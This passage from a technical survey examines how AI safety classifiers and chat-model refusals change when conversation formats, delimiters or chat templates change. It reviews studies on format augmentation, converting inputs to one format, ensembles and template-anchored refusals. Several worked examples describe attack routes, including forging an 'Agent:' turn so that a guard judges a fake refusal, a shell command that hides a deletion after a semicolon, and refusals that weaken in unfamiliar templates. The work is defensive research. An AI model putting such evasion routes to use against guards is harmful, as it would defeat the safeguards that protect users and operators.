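| Qwen3-8B | 63.4 / 41.6 | – | 66.8 / 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 / 51.9 | – | 64.2 / 45.8 |

Extra training alone accounts for almost half of Qwen3-0.6B's gain on the worst templates (4.6 of 9.8 points) and about a third of Llama 3.2 1B's. The rest probably comes from the variety of formats. A developer who compared a many-format classifier with a single-format one trained for fewer steps could therefore estimate the effect of variety at nearly twice its real size.

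Llama 3.1 8B is an exception. Its average score barely changed, and its score on the worst templates fell by 6.1 points. Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that it had less room to improve and gained little after the first 1,000 steps. That might explain why the average barely changed, but it doesn't really explain the drop on the worst templates. For a safety classifier, a loss on the worst format would matter more than a small rise in the average, because attackers can look for that format.

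Even the best methods left a gap between good and bad templates equal to 40–57% of performance. Some of this gap may have arisen because the models faced new tasks as well as new templates. A safety classifier's task stays the same when the delimiters change, which should make transfer easier.

The baseline was also trained on many templates, since one per dataset makes 48 across the training set, compared with about 300 for the other models. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of going from 48 templates to about 300, which could be much smaller than the benefit of going from one format to seven.

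Liu and colleagues used exam questions in four forms and also controlled for the amount of training. Extra training on multiple-choice questions raised GLM4-9B's accuracy on that form from 47.7% to 53.2%, but the improvement mostly didn't carry over to other forms. Accuracy on open-ended questions didn't change, and accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions fell from 24.8% to 22.6%.

Liu and colleagues found that their multi-format models did better, but they tested them on the same four forms used in training. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks, training on all four forms raised accuracy on open-ended questions from 23.4% to 24.6%, while training on multiple choice alone lowered it to 22.3%. This shows some transfer to new tasks, but the study did not test a fifth form.

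Changing a question from multiple-choice to open-ended also only weakly resembles changing the delimiters. An open-ended question requires the model to produce an answer instead of recognising one, whereas a classifier given new delimiters still has to give the same kind of verdict about the same words.

### More formats and added losses

If variety teaches a general skill, performance on held-out formats should rise as developers add more formats to the training data. Hejabi and colleagues tested this with Flip-Flop Consistency, a method that needs no correct labels. The model answers each item in every training template, and any answer that wins more than half of the votes becomes the label. The loss has two parts:

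- The first trains the model to give the majority answer in every template.
- The second pulls the outputs for uncertain or dissenting templates towards the average output of the templates that chose the majority answer most confidently. It also pulls those confident templates closer to one another.

If no answer wins a majority, the method skips the item.

Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four datasets in which the model judges whether one text follows from another. Three of them, ANLI R1, R2 and R3, have 15 templates each. For these, they trained the model on the first 5 templates and then on the first 10, and tested it on the last 5 each time. The fourth dataset, RTE, has 10 templates, 5 for training and 5 for testing.

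Accuracy (measured by F1) and agreement between templates generally improved on the held-out templates, and more training templates usually helped more. ANLI R3 was an exception, with a small dip at 10 training templates. It recovered at 15, but those 15 included the held-out templates, so the recovery isn't evidence of transfer.

The trained model was compared with the untrained model but not with one trained on a single template, so some of the improvement may come from practice at the task. More templates also mean more votes, which could make the labels more accurate. Either effect could make results better with 10 templates than with 5, even if the model had not learned to handle new formats in general. Training with true labels and a fixed number of steps would rule out both effects.

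The templates in this experiment reword the question and rearrange its parts, which is a larger change than swapping one delimiter for another, so the results are moderately encouraging for new delimiters. But all the templates for a dataset come from the same public collection, and nobody grouped them into families before choosing which to hold out, so some of the held-out templates may closely resemble the training ones.

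Training a safety classifier on its own majority label across formats would be risky. If the classifier misses a harmful request in four formats out of five, the majority label is "safe", and it learns to miss the request in the fifth format too. Something similar happened on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences: after training, two randomly chosen templates agreed on 87% of items, but F1 was only 10. Developers with labelled data can avoid this by training on the true labels.

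The second part of the loss also added little. Across 11 datasets, with every template included in training, the first part alone raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4, while the full method raised them by 11.6 and 8.9.

Sadrieh and Štefánik reached a similar conclusion with labelled data. They tested adding either PPCL, a loss that penalises different output probabilities for two templates, or CoIN, a contrastive loss on the model's internal representations. In most cases, training on many templates without either loss did as well or better, though CoIN had the best average on Qwen3-8B. A more thorough search for good settings might have helped both methods.

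The losses may not have helped more because PPCL's advantage in consistency didn't carry over to new tasks. On data from the training tasks, PPCL made both Llama models' outputs more similar across templates than any other method did. On the new tasks it had no such advantage, and Llama 3.2 1B's outputs varied more with PPCL than with any other multi-template method.

CoIN grouped prompts with the same meaning, but mainly at the answer tokens, where the loss applied. The effect almost vanished at the end of the prompt, the position that matters for a classifier like Shieldstral, which takes its score from the first token after the prompt. UniGuard's contrastive loss acts on a representation of the input, so it may not have this problem.

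The order of the training examples also made a difference. Sadrieh and Štefánik recommend either shuffling all the examples or using only one template in each batch. They advise against putting all the templated versions of an example in the same batch, because the updates for different templates pulled 57–64% of the model's parameters in conflicting directions.

The paper's scores don't clearly support its rejection of putting all of an example's templates in one batch. That method had the highest worst-template scores, 45.2 on Qwen3-0.6B and 37.9 on Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 44.9 and 36.3 for using one template per batch and 40.6 and 31.0 for shuffling. It did slightly worse on the best templates, but a developer concerned about attackers might accept that.

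### When only the delimiters change

The experiments above changed whole instructions or questions. Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) tested much smaller changes in an early experiment in *LoRA Soups*. They trained Llama-7b to count the words in a sentence that contain a given letter, and varied only the style of the field labels, the separators and the spacing. These changes resemble the differences between plain role labels, although the field labels mark a sentence and an answer rather than two speakers.

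The models were trained on 6,000 examples, in either one format or a mixture of two, and then tested on four unseen formats. Training on the mixture gave worse results than training on a single format, though two formats is only a small amount of variety.

Prabhakar and colleagues also tried training a separate model on each format and merging their weights. This worked well for one pair of formats, gave mixed results for another pair and failed for a third. With three formats, training on the mixture beat every merging method they tried, but this doesn't establish that mixed training beat training on one format.

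Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a change of delimiter, and its result is the most discouraging. In other respects it is the weakest evidence. It covers one narrow task and an early, fairly small model, and two formats may be too few for a model to learn what formats have in common. Modern base models have probably also seen far more varied markup. The result is a good reason not to assume transfer, although it is weak evidence of how a current classifier would behave.

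*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for making language models robust to minor formatting changes. It tests three model families and includes shifts in the data, which makes it much broader than a single counting task. It covers PPCL and fine-tuning on several prompts, according to Sadrieh and Štefánik, but concentrates on methods that operators apply when they use a model. Changes such as a new separator are closer to a new chat delimiter than the rewritten instructions in Sadrieh and Štefánik's own test are.

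### A general skill or a list of formats

A classifier trained on seven formats could reach a low training loss in two ways. It could learn to infer who said what from the whole text, which would also work in an eighth format. Or, since a model with billions of parameters can easily hold seven separate rules, it could learn one for each format, such as looking for "Agent:" in one and a closing XML tag in another.

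The best argument for a general skill is that much of what models learn from even one format transfers to others. Training on 2% of the SOTAB columns in a single template raised the F1 of Meng and colleagues' FLAN-UL2 from 49.3 to 74.4 with that template, from 41.1 to 70.4 with the chatty prompt and from 44.4 to 70.8 with the plain one. The gain was slightly larger on the two unseen prompts than on the training template, so most of what the model had learned about columns didn't depend on the template.

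The value of format augmentation therefore depends on how large a gap single-format training leaves on unseen formats. The gap was small for FLAN-UL2 on SOTAB, so adding formats would help little there. It was large for the fully fine-tuned Llama, where adding formats could help a great deal.

The argument that models learn a list of formats rather than a general skill is that training has worked most clearly when the test resembled the training data. Meng and colleagues' unseen prompts used familiar orders. On Sadrieh and Štefánik's new tasks, the average gains were 3 to 5 points for three models and almost nothing for the fourth. In Liu and colleagues' control, training on multiple-choice questions didn't help with open-ended ones at all. These results don't prove that the models learned separate rules, but a general skill should have produced more even gains.

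Safety classification also requires a model to keep track of speakers, which these tasks do not. In a table-labelling prompt, the template separates the data from the instructions, and a model that misreads a separator can often still recognise a list of cities. In a conversation, the same mistake can make a classifier judge the wrong speaker's words. None of the experiments measured whether a model could keep track of speakers in a new format.

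A classifier trained on many formats will therefore probably handle new role names in a familiar layout, but whether it will handle a new structure, such as JSON or an application log, is much less certain. Unseen formats can also differ greatly in difficulty. In ToolRosetta, for example, shell commands raised TS-Guard's false-positive rate four times as much as Python calls did. An average over unseen formats would hide that difference, so a test should report results for each format family separately.

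Developers could distinguish the two explanations by adding format families to the training data one at a time, keeping the number of examples fixed, and testing on JSON after each addition. If the classifier is learning a general skill, its JSON score should rise gradually as developers add bracketed, XML and Markdown conversations. If it is learning a list of formats, the score should stay nearly flat until they add a format very similar to JSON. Repeating the test with the families in a different order would show whether a rise came from the number of formats or from one particular format.

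## Converting inputs to one format, or averaging over several

Operators can also deal with format differences when the classifier is in use. They can convert every incoming conversation to the classifier's training format, which is called canonicalisation, or they can write each conversation in several formats, score each version and combine the scores. Canonicalisation is usually better when a program can recover the conversation exactly, because it needs no extra model calls or retraining.

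### Converting to the training format

A converter consists of a parser, which turns the incoming text back into a list of messages with roles, and a formatter, which writes that list in the training format. Let $p_f$ be the parser for format $f$, and let $r_0$ now be the training format. If the parser recovers every conversation exactly, so that $p_f(r_f(x)) = x$, then

$$v\big(r_0(p_f(r_f(x)))\big) = v(r_0(x))$$

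Converting every input to one format gives the classifier the same text whichever format a conversation arrived in, so its verdict can vary only as much as it would if the same prompt were run repeatedly.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger wrote a parser of this kind for ToolRosetta, in about forty lines of code. It rebuilds the original tool name and JSON arguments from an action in Python or shell form. The guards then receive their original input, which removes the rises of 21 to 47 points in false-positive rates. This result is guaranteed because the program that produced the Python and shell forms is reversible. The parser also restores the guards' original mistakes, including AgentDoG's many false alarms.

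The conversion has to reach the layer where the formats differ. Parsing the input was not enough to protect AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron from changes in format, because in the shell form the parsed record named `execute_bash` as the tool and held the real action as a string. An operator may also have to restore the list of tools, since an unused tool description could flip some verdicts.

### Where conversion fails

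Even a simple shell command can lose information. For example, `--amount 50` doesn't show whether 50 was a number or text, so a parser needs the tool's definition or a fixed convention to recover the original value exactly.

Code that an agent writes for itself is much harder to convert. Take this invented line of Python:

`for name in open('staff.txt'): send_money(recipient=name.strip(), amount=50)`

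No single JSON call is equivalent to it, because the recipients depend on a file the parser hasn't read. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that their parser is not a defence for arbitrary code.

A parser that reads only part of its input can be worse than no parser. Suppose an agent sends `send_money --recipient Anna --amount 50; rm -r backups`. If the parser stops at the semicolon, the guard receives only the harmless transfer and not the command that deletes the backups. The parser should therefore reject anything it can't read to the end, and the operator needs a rule for rejected inputs, such as giving the guard the raw text or sending the case to a person. Such inputs are not rare, since ToolRosetta's program couldn't read the arguments of about 6% of TS-Bench steps even in their original format.

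Free prose has no fixed grammar, so a language model would have to convert it. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger checked their prose sentences, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to recover the exact call from 9% of them. Its mistakes included treating a sentence's final full stop as part of a value. Using a model for conversion also adds a model call, and an attacker may have written some of the text the model reads.

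Actions written as prose may need conversion less than actions written as code. Rewriting actions as prose flipped only 2.2% of TS-Guard's AgentDojo verdicts above the placebo rate, far fewer than the shell form did. But the four guards that take parsed records, including StepGuard, rejected prose actions, so an operator who expects such actions would need a different guard.

Parsing text in an unknown chat format risks letting users forge turns. Suppose a parser starts a new message at every line beginning with "Agent:". A user could ask the chat model to end a harmful answer with the line "Agent: I can't help with that." The parser would split this line off as a separate message, and Llama Guard 4, whose instructions cover only the last "Agent" message, would assess the refusal instead of the harmful answer. Converting from the stored list of messages, before any program flattens it into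 text, avoids this.

The training format may also have no place for some of the content. *TWGuard* (2026) describes a guard model for a local linguistic context. Its developers turned JSON dialogues into question–answer pairs and then kept only the questions. That suits a classifier of prompts, but a follow-up such as "How much of it would I need?" can be impossible to judge without the earlier messages. Similarly, an operator who converts a tool log for a classifier trained only on "User:" and "Agent:" turns has no label for the tools' results.

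### One formatting function for training and deployment

A team that trains and deploys a classifier can avoid most mismatches by using the same formatting code for both. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) gives an example from outside safety. One model writes small text-editing programs, and another answers "yes" or "no" to whether a program will work on new inputs. As in Shieldstral, the score comes from the logits for the two answers.

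Strozzi's system uses the same formatting functions for training and inference. It stores the chat template next to each set of trained weights, and a script confirms that the live tokenizer produces the same text byte for byte. Strozzi didn't test the system without these precautions, so the paper doesn't show how much they help.

Developers of a public classifier could publish their formatting function with the weights, along with a few sample conversations and the token IDs they should produce. Operators could then rerun the samples after every software update. This check would catch even a missing space next to a marker, which is the only difference between some of Mistral's templates.

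### Averages and majority votes

Scoring several renderings of a conversation usually requires parsing it first, because a program must locate the turns before it can rewrite them. An operator who can parse the conversation exactly could also convert it to the training format and score it with one model call. Averaging over renderings is therefore worth the extra model calls only if it gives better verdicts than the training format alone. When the conversation can't be parsed, the operator can still vary the instructions around it.

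With $K$ renderings and scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$, the average score is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

A majority vote instead turns each score into a verdict and picks the more common one. The two methods can disagree, as in these invented cases with a threshold of 0.5:

| Scores in five formats | Average | Verdict by average | Verdict by vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.45, 0.45, 0.40 | 0.63 | Unsafe | Safe (3 to 2) |
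| 0.60, 0.60, 0.55, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.47 | Safe | Unsafe (4 to 1) |

Averaging reflects how confident each score is, which helps when confidence is informative but lets one badly handled format outweigh four others. Voting limits the influence of any one format and also works with classifiers that give only a written verdict.

The usual argument for voting is that separate errors rarely coincide. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states a theorem about an odd number of models that are each right more than half the time. If five models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 99.1% of the time.

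One classifier's errors on five renderings of a conversation won't be nearly as independent. Suppose the classifier misclassifies the same 8% of conversations in every format because of their content, and makes random errors on 2% of the rest in each format. A vote over five formats would lower the error rate from 9.8% to 8.0%, because it removes only the random errors.

Weng and colleagues, who tested safety judges with reworded policies, make a similar argument for combining different models but leave testing it to future work. They treat the judges' flips as roughly independent because, for any two judges, both flipped on fewer than 20% of the items where at least one did. This is weaker support than it seems, because two judges that each flipped 8% of their verdicts independently would have an overlap of only about 4%. An overlap close to 20% would be a sign of shared errors.

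### How well averaging has worked

Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) introduced Template Ensembles, a method that averages over prompt formats, in *Mind Your Format*. They tested language models on text classification with a few solved examples in the prompt. On a sentiment task with two examples, Llama 2 70B averaged 83% accuracy with a single random template and 95% with an ensemble of five, while the standard deviation fell from 14 points to 1. Accuracy usually peaked at four or five templates. Voting did poorly on tasks with many classes, but this limitation hardly applies to a choice between safe and unsafe.

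A later comparison was less favourable. Seleznyov and colleagues tested eight models on 52 tasks and measured the spread, the difference in accuracy between a model's best and worst formats. Template Ensembles significantly reduced the spread on four models, but accuracy was lower than with ordinary prompting. The cause was sometimes a single poor format that dragged down the average, as in the second row of the table above. (Fine-tuning on varied formats reduced the spread on only one model.)

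Batch calibration, which needs only one call per item, reduced the spread on six of the eight models. It subtracts each label's average score over a batch of inputs, because a format that pushes every input towards one label should raise that label's average. The method assumes that the labels are roughly balanced, and its performance dropped more than any other method's when one class made up 90% of the data. Most traffic to a safety classifier is harmless, so the correction could remove a justified lean towards "safe" and make the classifier flag far too much.

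Seleznyov and colleagues also found that every model was more stable across formats when they selected its most probable answer than when it generated the answer as text. An operator whose classifier can return token probabilities can try this first, since it takes less compute than averaging.

### A test on safety classification of images

The most relevant test of averaging is Weng, Li and Martin (2026), *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*. The study evaluated seven general-purpose vision-language models on UnsafeBench, which has images, and HoliSafe-Bench, which pairs images with written queries. Each model classified every item under 15 equivalent prompts, and the score came from the first token of its answer. The prompts differed in wording and in what the model could write after its verdict, but the format of the judged content stayed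 the same.

For a typical item, the standard deviation of the 15 scores was between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. That is enough to move many items across a threshold of 0.5. The models were wrong most often on the items whose scores varied most. On HoliSafe-Bench, Qwen3-VL-8B's error rate was 15% in the most stable tenth of items and 53% in the least stable tenth.

Weng, Li and Martin measured score quality by log loss, the same cross-entropy used in training, calculated on test items. The average of all 15 scores had a lower log loss than the best single prompt in 13 of 14 model-benchmark combinations. Averaging over three prompts gave 60% of the improvement over a typical single prompt, five gave 76% and seven gave 83%.

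Much of this improvement came from correcting overconfidence. Averaging helped less with telling safe items from unsafe ones, as its AUC beat the median prompt's in only 9 of the 14 combinations. On HoliSafe-Bench, the averaged scores had a higher log loss than a constant score of 0.403 for every item, which is the share of unsafe items in the UnsafeBench training data.

Of 13 ways to merge the scores, the plain average had the lowest log loss in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the median came last on average. Majority voting wasn't among the 13. The median of 15 scores always falls on the same side of 0.5 as the majority, but log loss also depends on confidence, so this ranking doesn't show whether averaging or voting gives more correct verdicts.

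An operator with labelled data can use less compute by choosing one prompt and calibrating its scores. When the labels came from UnsafeBench, the single calibrated prompt beat a calibrated average on new UnsafeBench items for all seven models. On HoliSafe-Bench, without further adjustment, the calibrated average was better for six of the seven. Averaging therefore seems most useful when the deployment data differ from the labelled data.

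Neither method kept the false-positive rate near its target on new data. Thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate on UnsafeBench gave average rates of 16% to 20% on HoliSafe-Bench, with or without calibration. An operator who averages scores still has to check the threshold on real traffic.

### The cost of five renderings

Five renderings take five model calls. The computing time reported by Weng, Li and Martin works out to about 0.3 seconds per call on one A100 graphics processor. At that speed, classifying a million items a day would take about 4 processors with one prompt per item and about 18 with five. A small text classifier would be faster, but the ratio would be similar. Running the five calls in parallel avoids most of the extra delay, but not the extra computation.

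An operator could save calls by scoring one rendering first and adding the other four only when the score is between, say, 0.1 and 0.9. If 10% of items fall in that range, the average is 1.4 calls per item. But confident mistakes would never be rechecked. In 9 of the 14 combinations in the image study, most of the mistakes with a typical prompt had over 90% confidence.

### Varying the examples inside one prompt

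Mixture of Formats is a method intended to get the benefit of several formats from a single call. In *Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles*, Ngweta, Kate and colleagues (2025) put five solved examples in each prompt, each in a different style, and told the model to rewrite them in another style. This was meant to make the model less likely to associate a style with an answer.

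The tests covered four models on 16 datasets, with ten versions of each prompt. Mixing formats often reduced the spread between the best and worst versions, but on some datasets it increased the spread. On a task of sorting stereotypes into four types, Llama 3 70B scored between 81% and 86% with ordinary prompts and between 88% and 90% with mixed formats. On another stereotype task, its average accuracy rose from 15% to 77% while the spread barely changed, so mixing formats seems to have fixed some problem other than sensitivity to style.

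Several of the datasets involve toxic language or stereotypes, but Ngweta and colleagues didn't test the method as a safety classifier of conversations or compare it with Template Ensembles. The method also needs a prompt with room for examples, so it is an option for a general-purpose model with a safety prompt, but not for a guard like Llama Guard 4, whose fixed template contains no solved examples.

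### Choosing a method

Training on many formats makes the most sense for input that a program can't parse, and for classifiers meant for public release. Its benefit on unseen formats is uncertain, so an operator who can convert the input exactly to one format should do that first. Averaging over differently worded instructions suits general-purpose models and guards trained on varied instructions. Averaging is riskier for a guard like ShieldGemma, whose accuracy depends heavily on its instruction template.

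| Does the operator control the format? | Can a program parse it without loss? | Are extra model calls affordable? | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Either | Either | Write every conversation with the classifier's own formatting function |
| No | Yes | No | Convert to the training format |
| No | Yes | Yes | Convert to the training format, and add averaging only if it improves verdicts in a test |
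| No | No | Yes | Use a classifier trained on many formats, and test whether averaging over instruction wordings helps |
| No | No | No | Use a classifier trained on many formats, and check its flip rate on the formats that arrive |

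## Chat models whose refusals depend on the template

A chat model also makes safety decisions, because it can refuse harmful requests. Developers usually train it to refuse in one format, its own chat template. Because of this, its refusals can weaken in other formats, just as a classifier's verdicts can change.

Unlike a safety classifier, a chat model has no inner rendering, so the chat template itself varies. Chat models are also used for other tasks, and when a developer trains one further on maths or customer service, the training changes the same parameters that produce refusals. Much of the research is about refusals that weaken in this way.

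Researchers usually measure this with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{harmful requests that get a harmful answer}}{\text{all harmful requests in the test}}$$

Many tests that report an attack success rate (ASR) use plain requests with no trick, despite the word "attack". The nearest equivalent for a classifier is the share of unsafe items that it misses. ASR excludes harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect 0%. It also depends on the judge, which is usually another language model, so figures from different studies are not comparable.

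### Where the refusal comes from

A chat template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to close it and open the assistant's reply. Each token in a language model can draw only on earlier ones, so these closing tokens can contain information about the request, unlike the tokens before it. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that chat models rely too heavily on the information in these closing tokens when they refuse or comply. They call this template-anchored safety alignment.

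They first examined attention weights, which set how much a model draws on each earlier token. They ran pairs of harmful and harmless requests of equal length through six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. On harmful requests, the weights tended to shift from the request to the template's closing tokens. For example, one part of Llama 3 8B gave most weight to the word "tea" in a harmless request, but to the template's word "assistant" when the request was harmful.

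Attention weights show only a correlation, so Leong and colleagues ran a second experiment to test for causation. They gave each model a harmful request but replaced some of its internal values with values from a harmless request. Replacing values at the closing tokens, in just a few attention heads, moved the models strongly towards complying. Replacing values at the request's tokens had much less effect in most of the models. When the researchers kept replacing the values while the models wrote full answers, the attack success rate (ASR) rose sharply.

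This is good evidence that the models store their assessment of a request at the closing tokens. It doesn't show that the assessment depends on those particular tokens, because a model might gather the same information at whatever tokens come last. A tester would have to change the template to find out.

As part of a larger study, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested three small chat models with and without their chat templates in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. On HarmBench, switching from the chat template to a plain instruction format raised the attack success rate for all three: from 12% to 35% for Llama 3.2 3B, from 12% to 18% for Gemma 2 2B and from 18% to 34% for Qwen2.5 3B. The models still refused most of the requests, so much of what they had learned carried over to the plain format.

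Leong and colleagues also tried to make refusals less dependent on the closing tokens. They took the direction $d$ in a model's internal state that best separates harmful from harmless requests at those tokens, and found that it also picks out harmful text in the model's answers. While the model writes, their method checks the internal state $x_i$ at each new token and changes it if the harmfulness signal is above a threshold $\lambda$:

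$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \alpha d \quad \text{if } x_i \cdot d > \lambda$$

The added term strengthens the signal, which makes the model more likely to refuse partway through its answer. Without retraining, this cut the attack success rate of the most successful of three known attack methods from 94.3% to 11.9% on Gemma 2 9B and from 56.6% to 16.2% on Llama 3 8B.

The method leaves the original mechanism in place and adds a second check, which works much like a response classifier built from the model's own internal state. The attack success rates don't measure how often the check interrupts a harmless answer, which an operator would need to know before using the method.

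### Fine-tuning and the template

Later training can also affect refusals differently depending on the template. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B Chat on harmless school maths problems, then tested it on 400 direct harmful requests. They trained with several templates and tested each resulting model with all of them. The table shows the ASR for three of the templates, counting only answers that GPT-4 gave the highest harm score.

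| Template in fine-tuning | Tested with plain template | Tested with added task wording | Tested with safety prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 2.8% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Plain template | 11.0% | 20.5% | 1.1% |
| Added task wording | 8.1% | 46.4% | 1.0% |
| Safety prompt | 6.8% | 18.9% | 18.1% |

In each column, the least safe model is the one fine-tuned with the same template used in the test. The pattern is less regular along the rows. For example, the model trained on the plain template was less safe with the added task wording than with its own template. GPT-3.5 Turbo also had one exception to the column pattern, because the version trained on the plain template was the safest of its three fine-tuned versions when tested with that template.

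Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without the safety prompt and adding it at deployment. Compared with using the prompt at both stages, this lowered the attack success rate from 18.1% to 1.1%, while accuracy on the maths problems fell only from 33.5% to 30.0%.

A classifier usually does worse when the test format differs from the training format, but the same mismatch helped preserve Llama's refusals. The two findings are compatible if what a model learns is partly specific to the format it was trained in. A classifier learns to recognise harm during training, so it loses some of that ability in a new format. Fine-tuning on maths weakened Llama's refusals, so a new format avoided some of the damage.

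The table provides little evidence about delimiters, however. All three templates have the same bracketed markers and differ mainly in wording, although the safety prompt is also enclosed in its own special tokens. Lyu and colleagues also tested a minimal template without the markers, and a mismatch had a much smaller effect there. When they tested with the minimal template, the ASR was 40.1% after fine-tuning with the same template and 34.1% after fine-tuning with the plain template, which has the markers. The large drop in the table comes from adding a safety prompt that was absent during fine-tuning.

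### Distillation in two formats

In knowledge distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each next token. The September 2026 study by Budathoki and colleagues tested whether the template matters here too. Three students learned from about 11,000 harmless instructions and answers, either in their own chat template or in a plain format. All the tests in this table used the chat template:

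| Student | Test | ASR before | ASR after plain format | ASR after chat template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

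The chat template did more damage than the plain format in every row, though the difference varies a lot. This agrees with the earlier finding that safety falls most when training and testing share a template, and extends it to a change of delimiters, since the plain format has none of the models' special tokens.

Budathoki and colleagues suggest distilling in a plain format and deploying in the chat template. Their own tests in the plain format are a reason for caution. After plain-format distillation, Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench was 41.0% in the plain format, up from 19.9% before, and the other two students also became less safe there. Part of the damage had moved to a format that the standard test doesn't cover. (Gemma did still worse in the plain format after chat-template distillation, at 71.5%.)

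The role of the teacher is less clear. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause, but Gemma's ASR rose by only 2.3 points when the student alone used the chat template and by 0.9 when the teacher alone did, compared with 35.3 when both did. Ordinary fine-tuning in the chat template, with no teacher, raised it by 37.1 points. A teacher whose template differed from the student's therefore seems to have protected the student. It may have done so by preventing the student from learning much, and we can't rule that out from the safety scores.

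The study also mixed the two formats, which looks like a test of format augmentation. With half the examples in each format, Gemma's task performance improved 93% as much as with the chat template alone, and its ASR on SORRY-Bench rose 65% as much. The same mixture left Llama safer on HarmBench (23.1%) than either format alone.

These results aren't evidence against format augmentation for safety training, because the training data had no harmful requests or refusals. Mixing formats could only change how the side effects of ordinary training were distributed across formats. A fair test would train on harmful requests and their refusals written in several formats. Lyu and colleagues similarly proposed in 2024 that developers vary the templates when they first train a model to be safe.

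### Repairing refusals with two teachers

*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a repair made in one template works in another. The study started with chat models that had learned a useful task, such as writing SQL queries, from data that also contained harmful examples. The models did the task well but answered about 60% of harmful requests. Whoever repairs such a model may not know which template the harmful examples used.

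Their method, ROPD, published in July 2026, trains the damaged model to imitate two fixed teachers. On harmful requests it imitates the original model, from before the damage. On ordinary task examples it imitates the damaged model itself, which still has the skill. At each token, the loss compares the teacher's probabilities $q$ with the student's probabilities $p$ for the teacher's $K$ most likely tokens, and puts all other tokens together in one remainder, $\bar q$ or $\bar p$:

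$$\ell = \sum_{v \in \text{top } K} q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} + \bar q \,\ln\frac{\bar q}{\bar p}$$

Suppose $K$ is 1, the original model gives a probability of 0.9 to a word that begins a refusal, and the student gives it 0.2. The loss is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8), or 1.15. It falls to zero when the student also gives that word 0.9.

Guo and colleagues compared ROPD with four other repairs. SSRD corrects a model's internal representations, RESTA adds a "safety vector" to its weights, soft-SFT retrains it on refusals with extra weight on some tokens, and rollback restores some of the original weights. This table shows the ASR on Llama 2 7B after damage in its chat template:

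| Repair | Repaired and tested in chat template | Repaired and tested in minimal template | Repaired in chat template, tested in minimal template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROPD | 2.4% | 28.3% | 19.7% |
| SSRD | 3.1% | 46.3% | 22.3% |
| RESTA | 6.3% | 53.1% | 24.1% |
| soft-SFT | 6.3% | 49.9% | 36.4% |
| Rollback | 30.9% | 28.9% | 42.3% |

When the repair used a different template from the damage, the attack success rate rose from 3.1% to 46.3% for SSRD and from 2.4% to 28.3% for ROPD. ROPD kept the model's SQL skill in all three conditions, whereas soft-SFT destroyed it in the minimal template.

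The first two columns differ in the test template as well as the repair template, and even the undamaged Llama 2 was less safe in the minimal template. Its ASR was 1.7% in the chat template and 18.6% in the minimal one, so 18.6 points of SSRD's 46.3% were there before any damage.

ROPD's ASR of 19.7% in the third column is a weakness, but it is only 1.1 points above the original model's. The repair restored the original refusals almost completely, along with their dependence on the template. Guo and colleagues describe those refusals as largely independent of the template, but their own measurements contradict this. The original Gemma 2 9B had an ASR of 2.4% in its chat template, 6.7% in the minimal one and 49.9% in a third template that the researchers wrote.

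A separate experiment isolates the effect of the repair template by always testing in the chat template, where the damage was. With 1,500 training examples, ROPD reduced the ASR to 2.4% when repair used the chat template, but only to 35.6% when it used the minimal one. With 6,500 examples, the ASR was 1.8% and 26.0% respectively, so more data helped somewhat but didn't make up for training in the wrong format.

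Each of these repairs used a single template, and ROPD always gave the teacher and student the same one. A natural next step would be to give the original model each harmful request in its chat template, where it refuses most reliably, and train the student to give the same answer in several other templates. This may not work well, because students in the distillation experiments changed much less when their teacher used a different template from theirs.

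### Hiding the template during training

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, come closer to training one behaviour across formats. Their method, from September 2026, is for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. It trains the model to give the same safe response $y$ to a harmful request whether it can see the template tokens ($X$) or not ($X_{\text{hidden}}$):

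$$L = -\ln \pi(y \mid X) - \alpha \ln \pi(y \mid X_{\text{hidden}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the response, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The program hides the template by blocking attention to its tokens and leaves everything else in place. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response with the template visible. If a judge rates the response as safe, training also makes it more likely with the template hidden.

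The method trains the model towards the same response whether the template is visible or hidden, so it is a kind of format augmentation with two formats. Its developers call it consistency regularisation, but the formula has no term comparing the two outputs, which a consistency loss would have.

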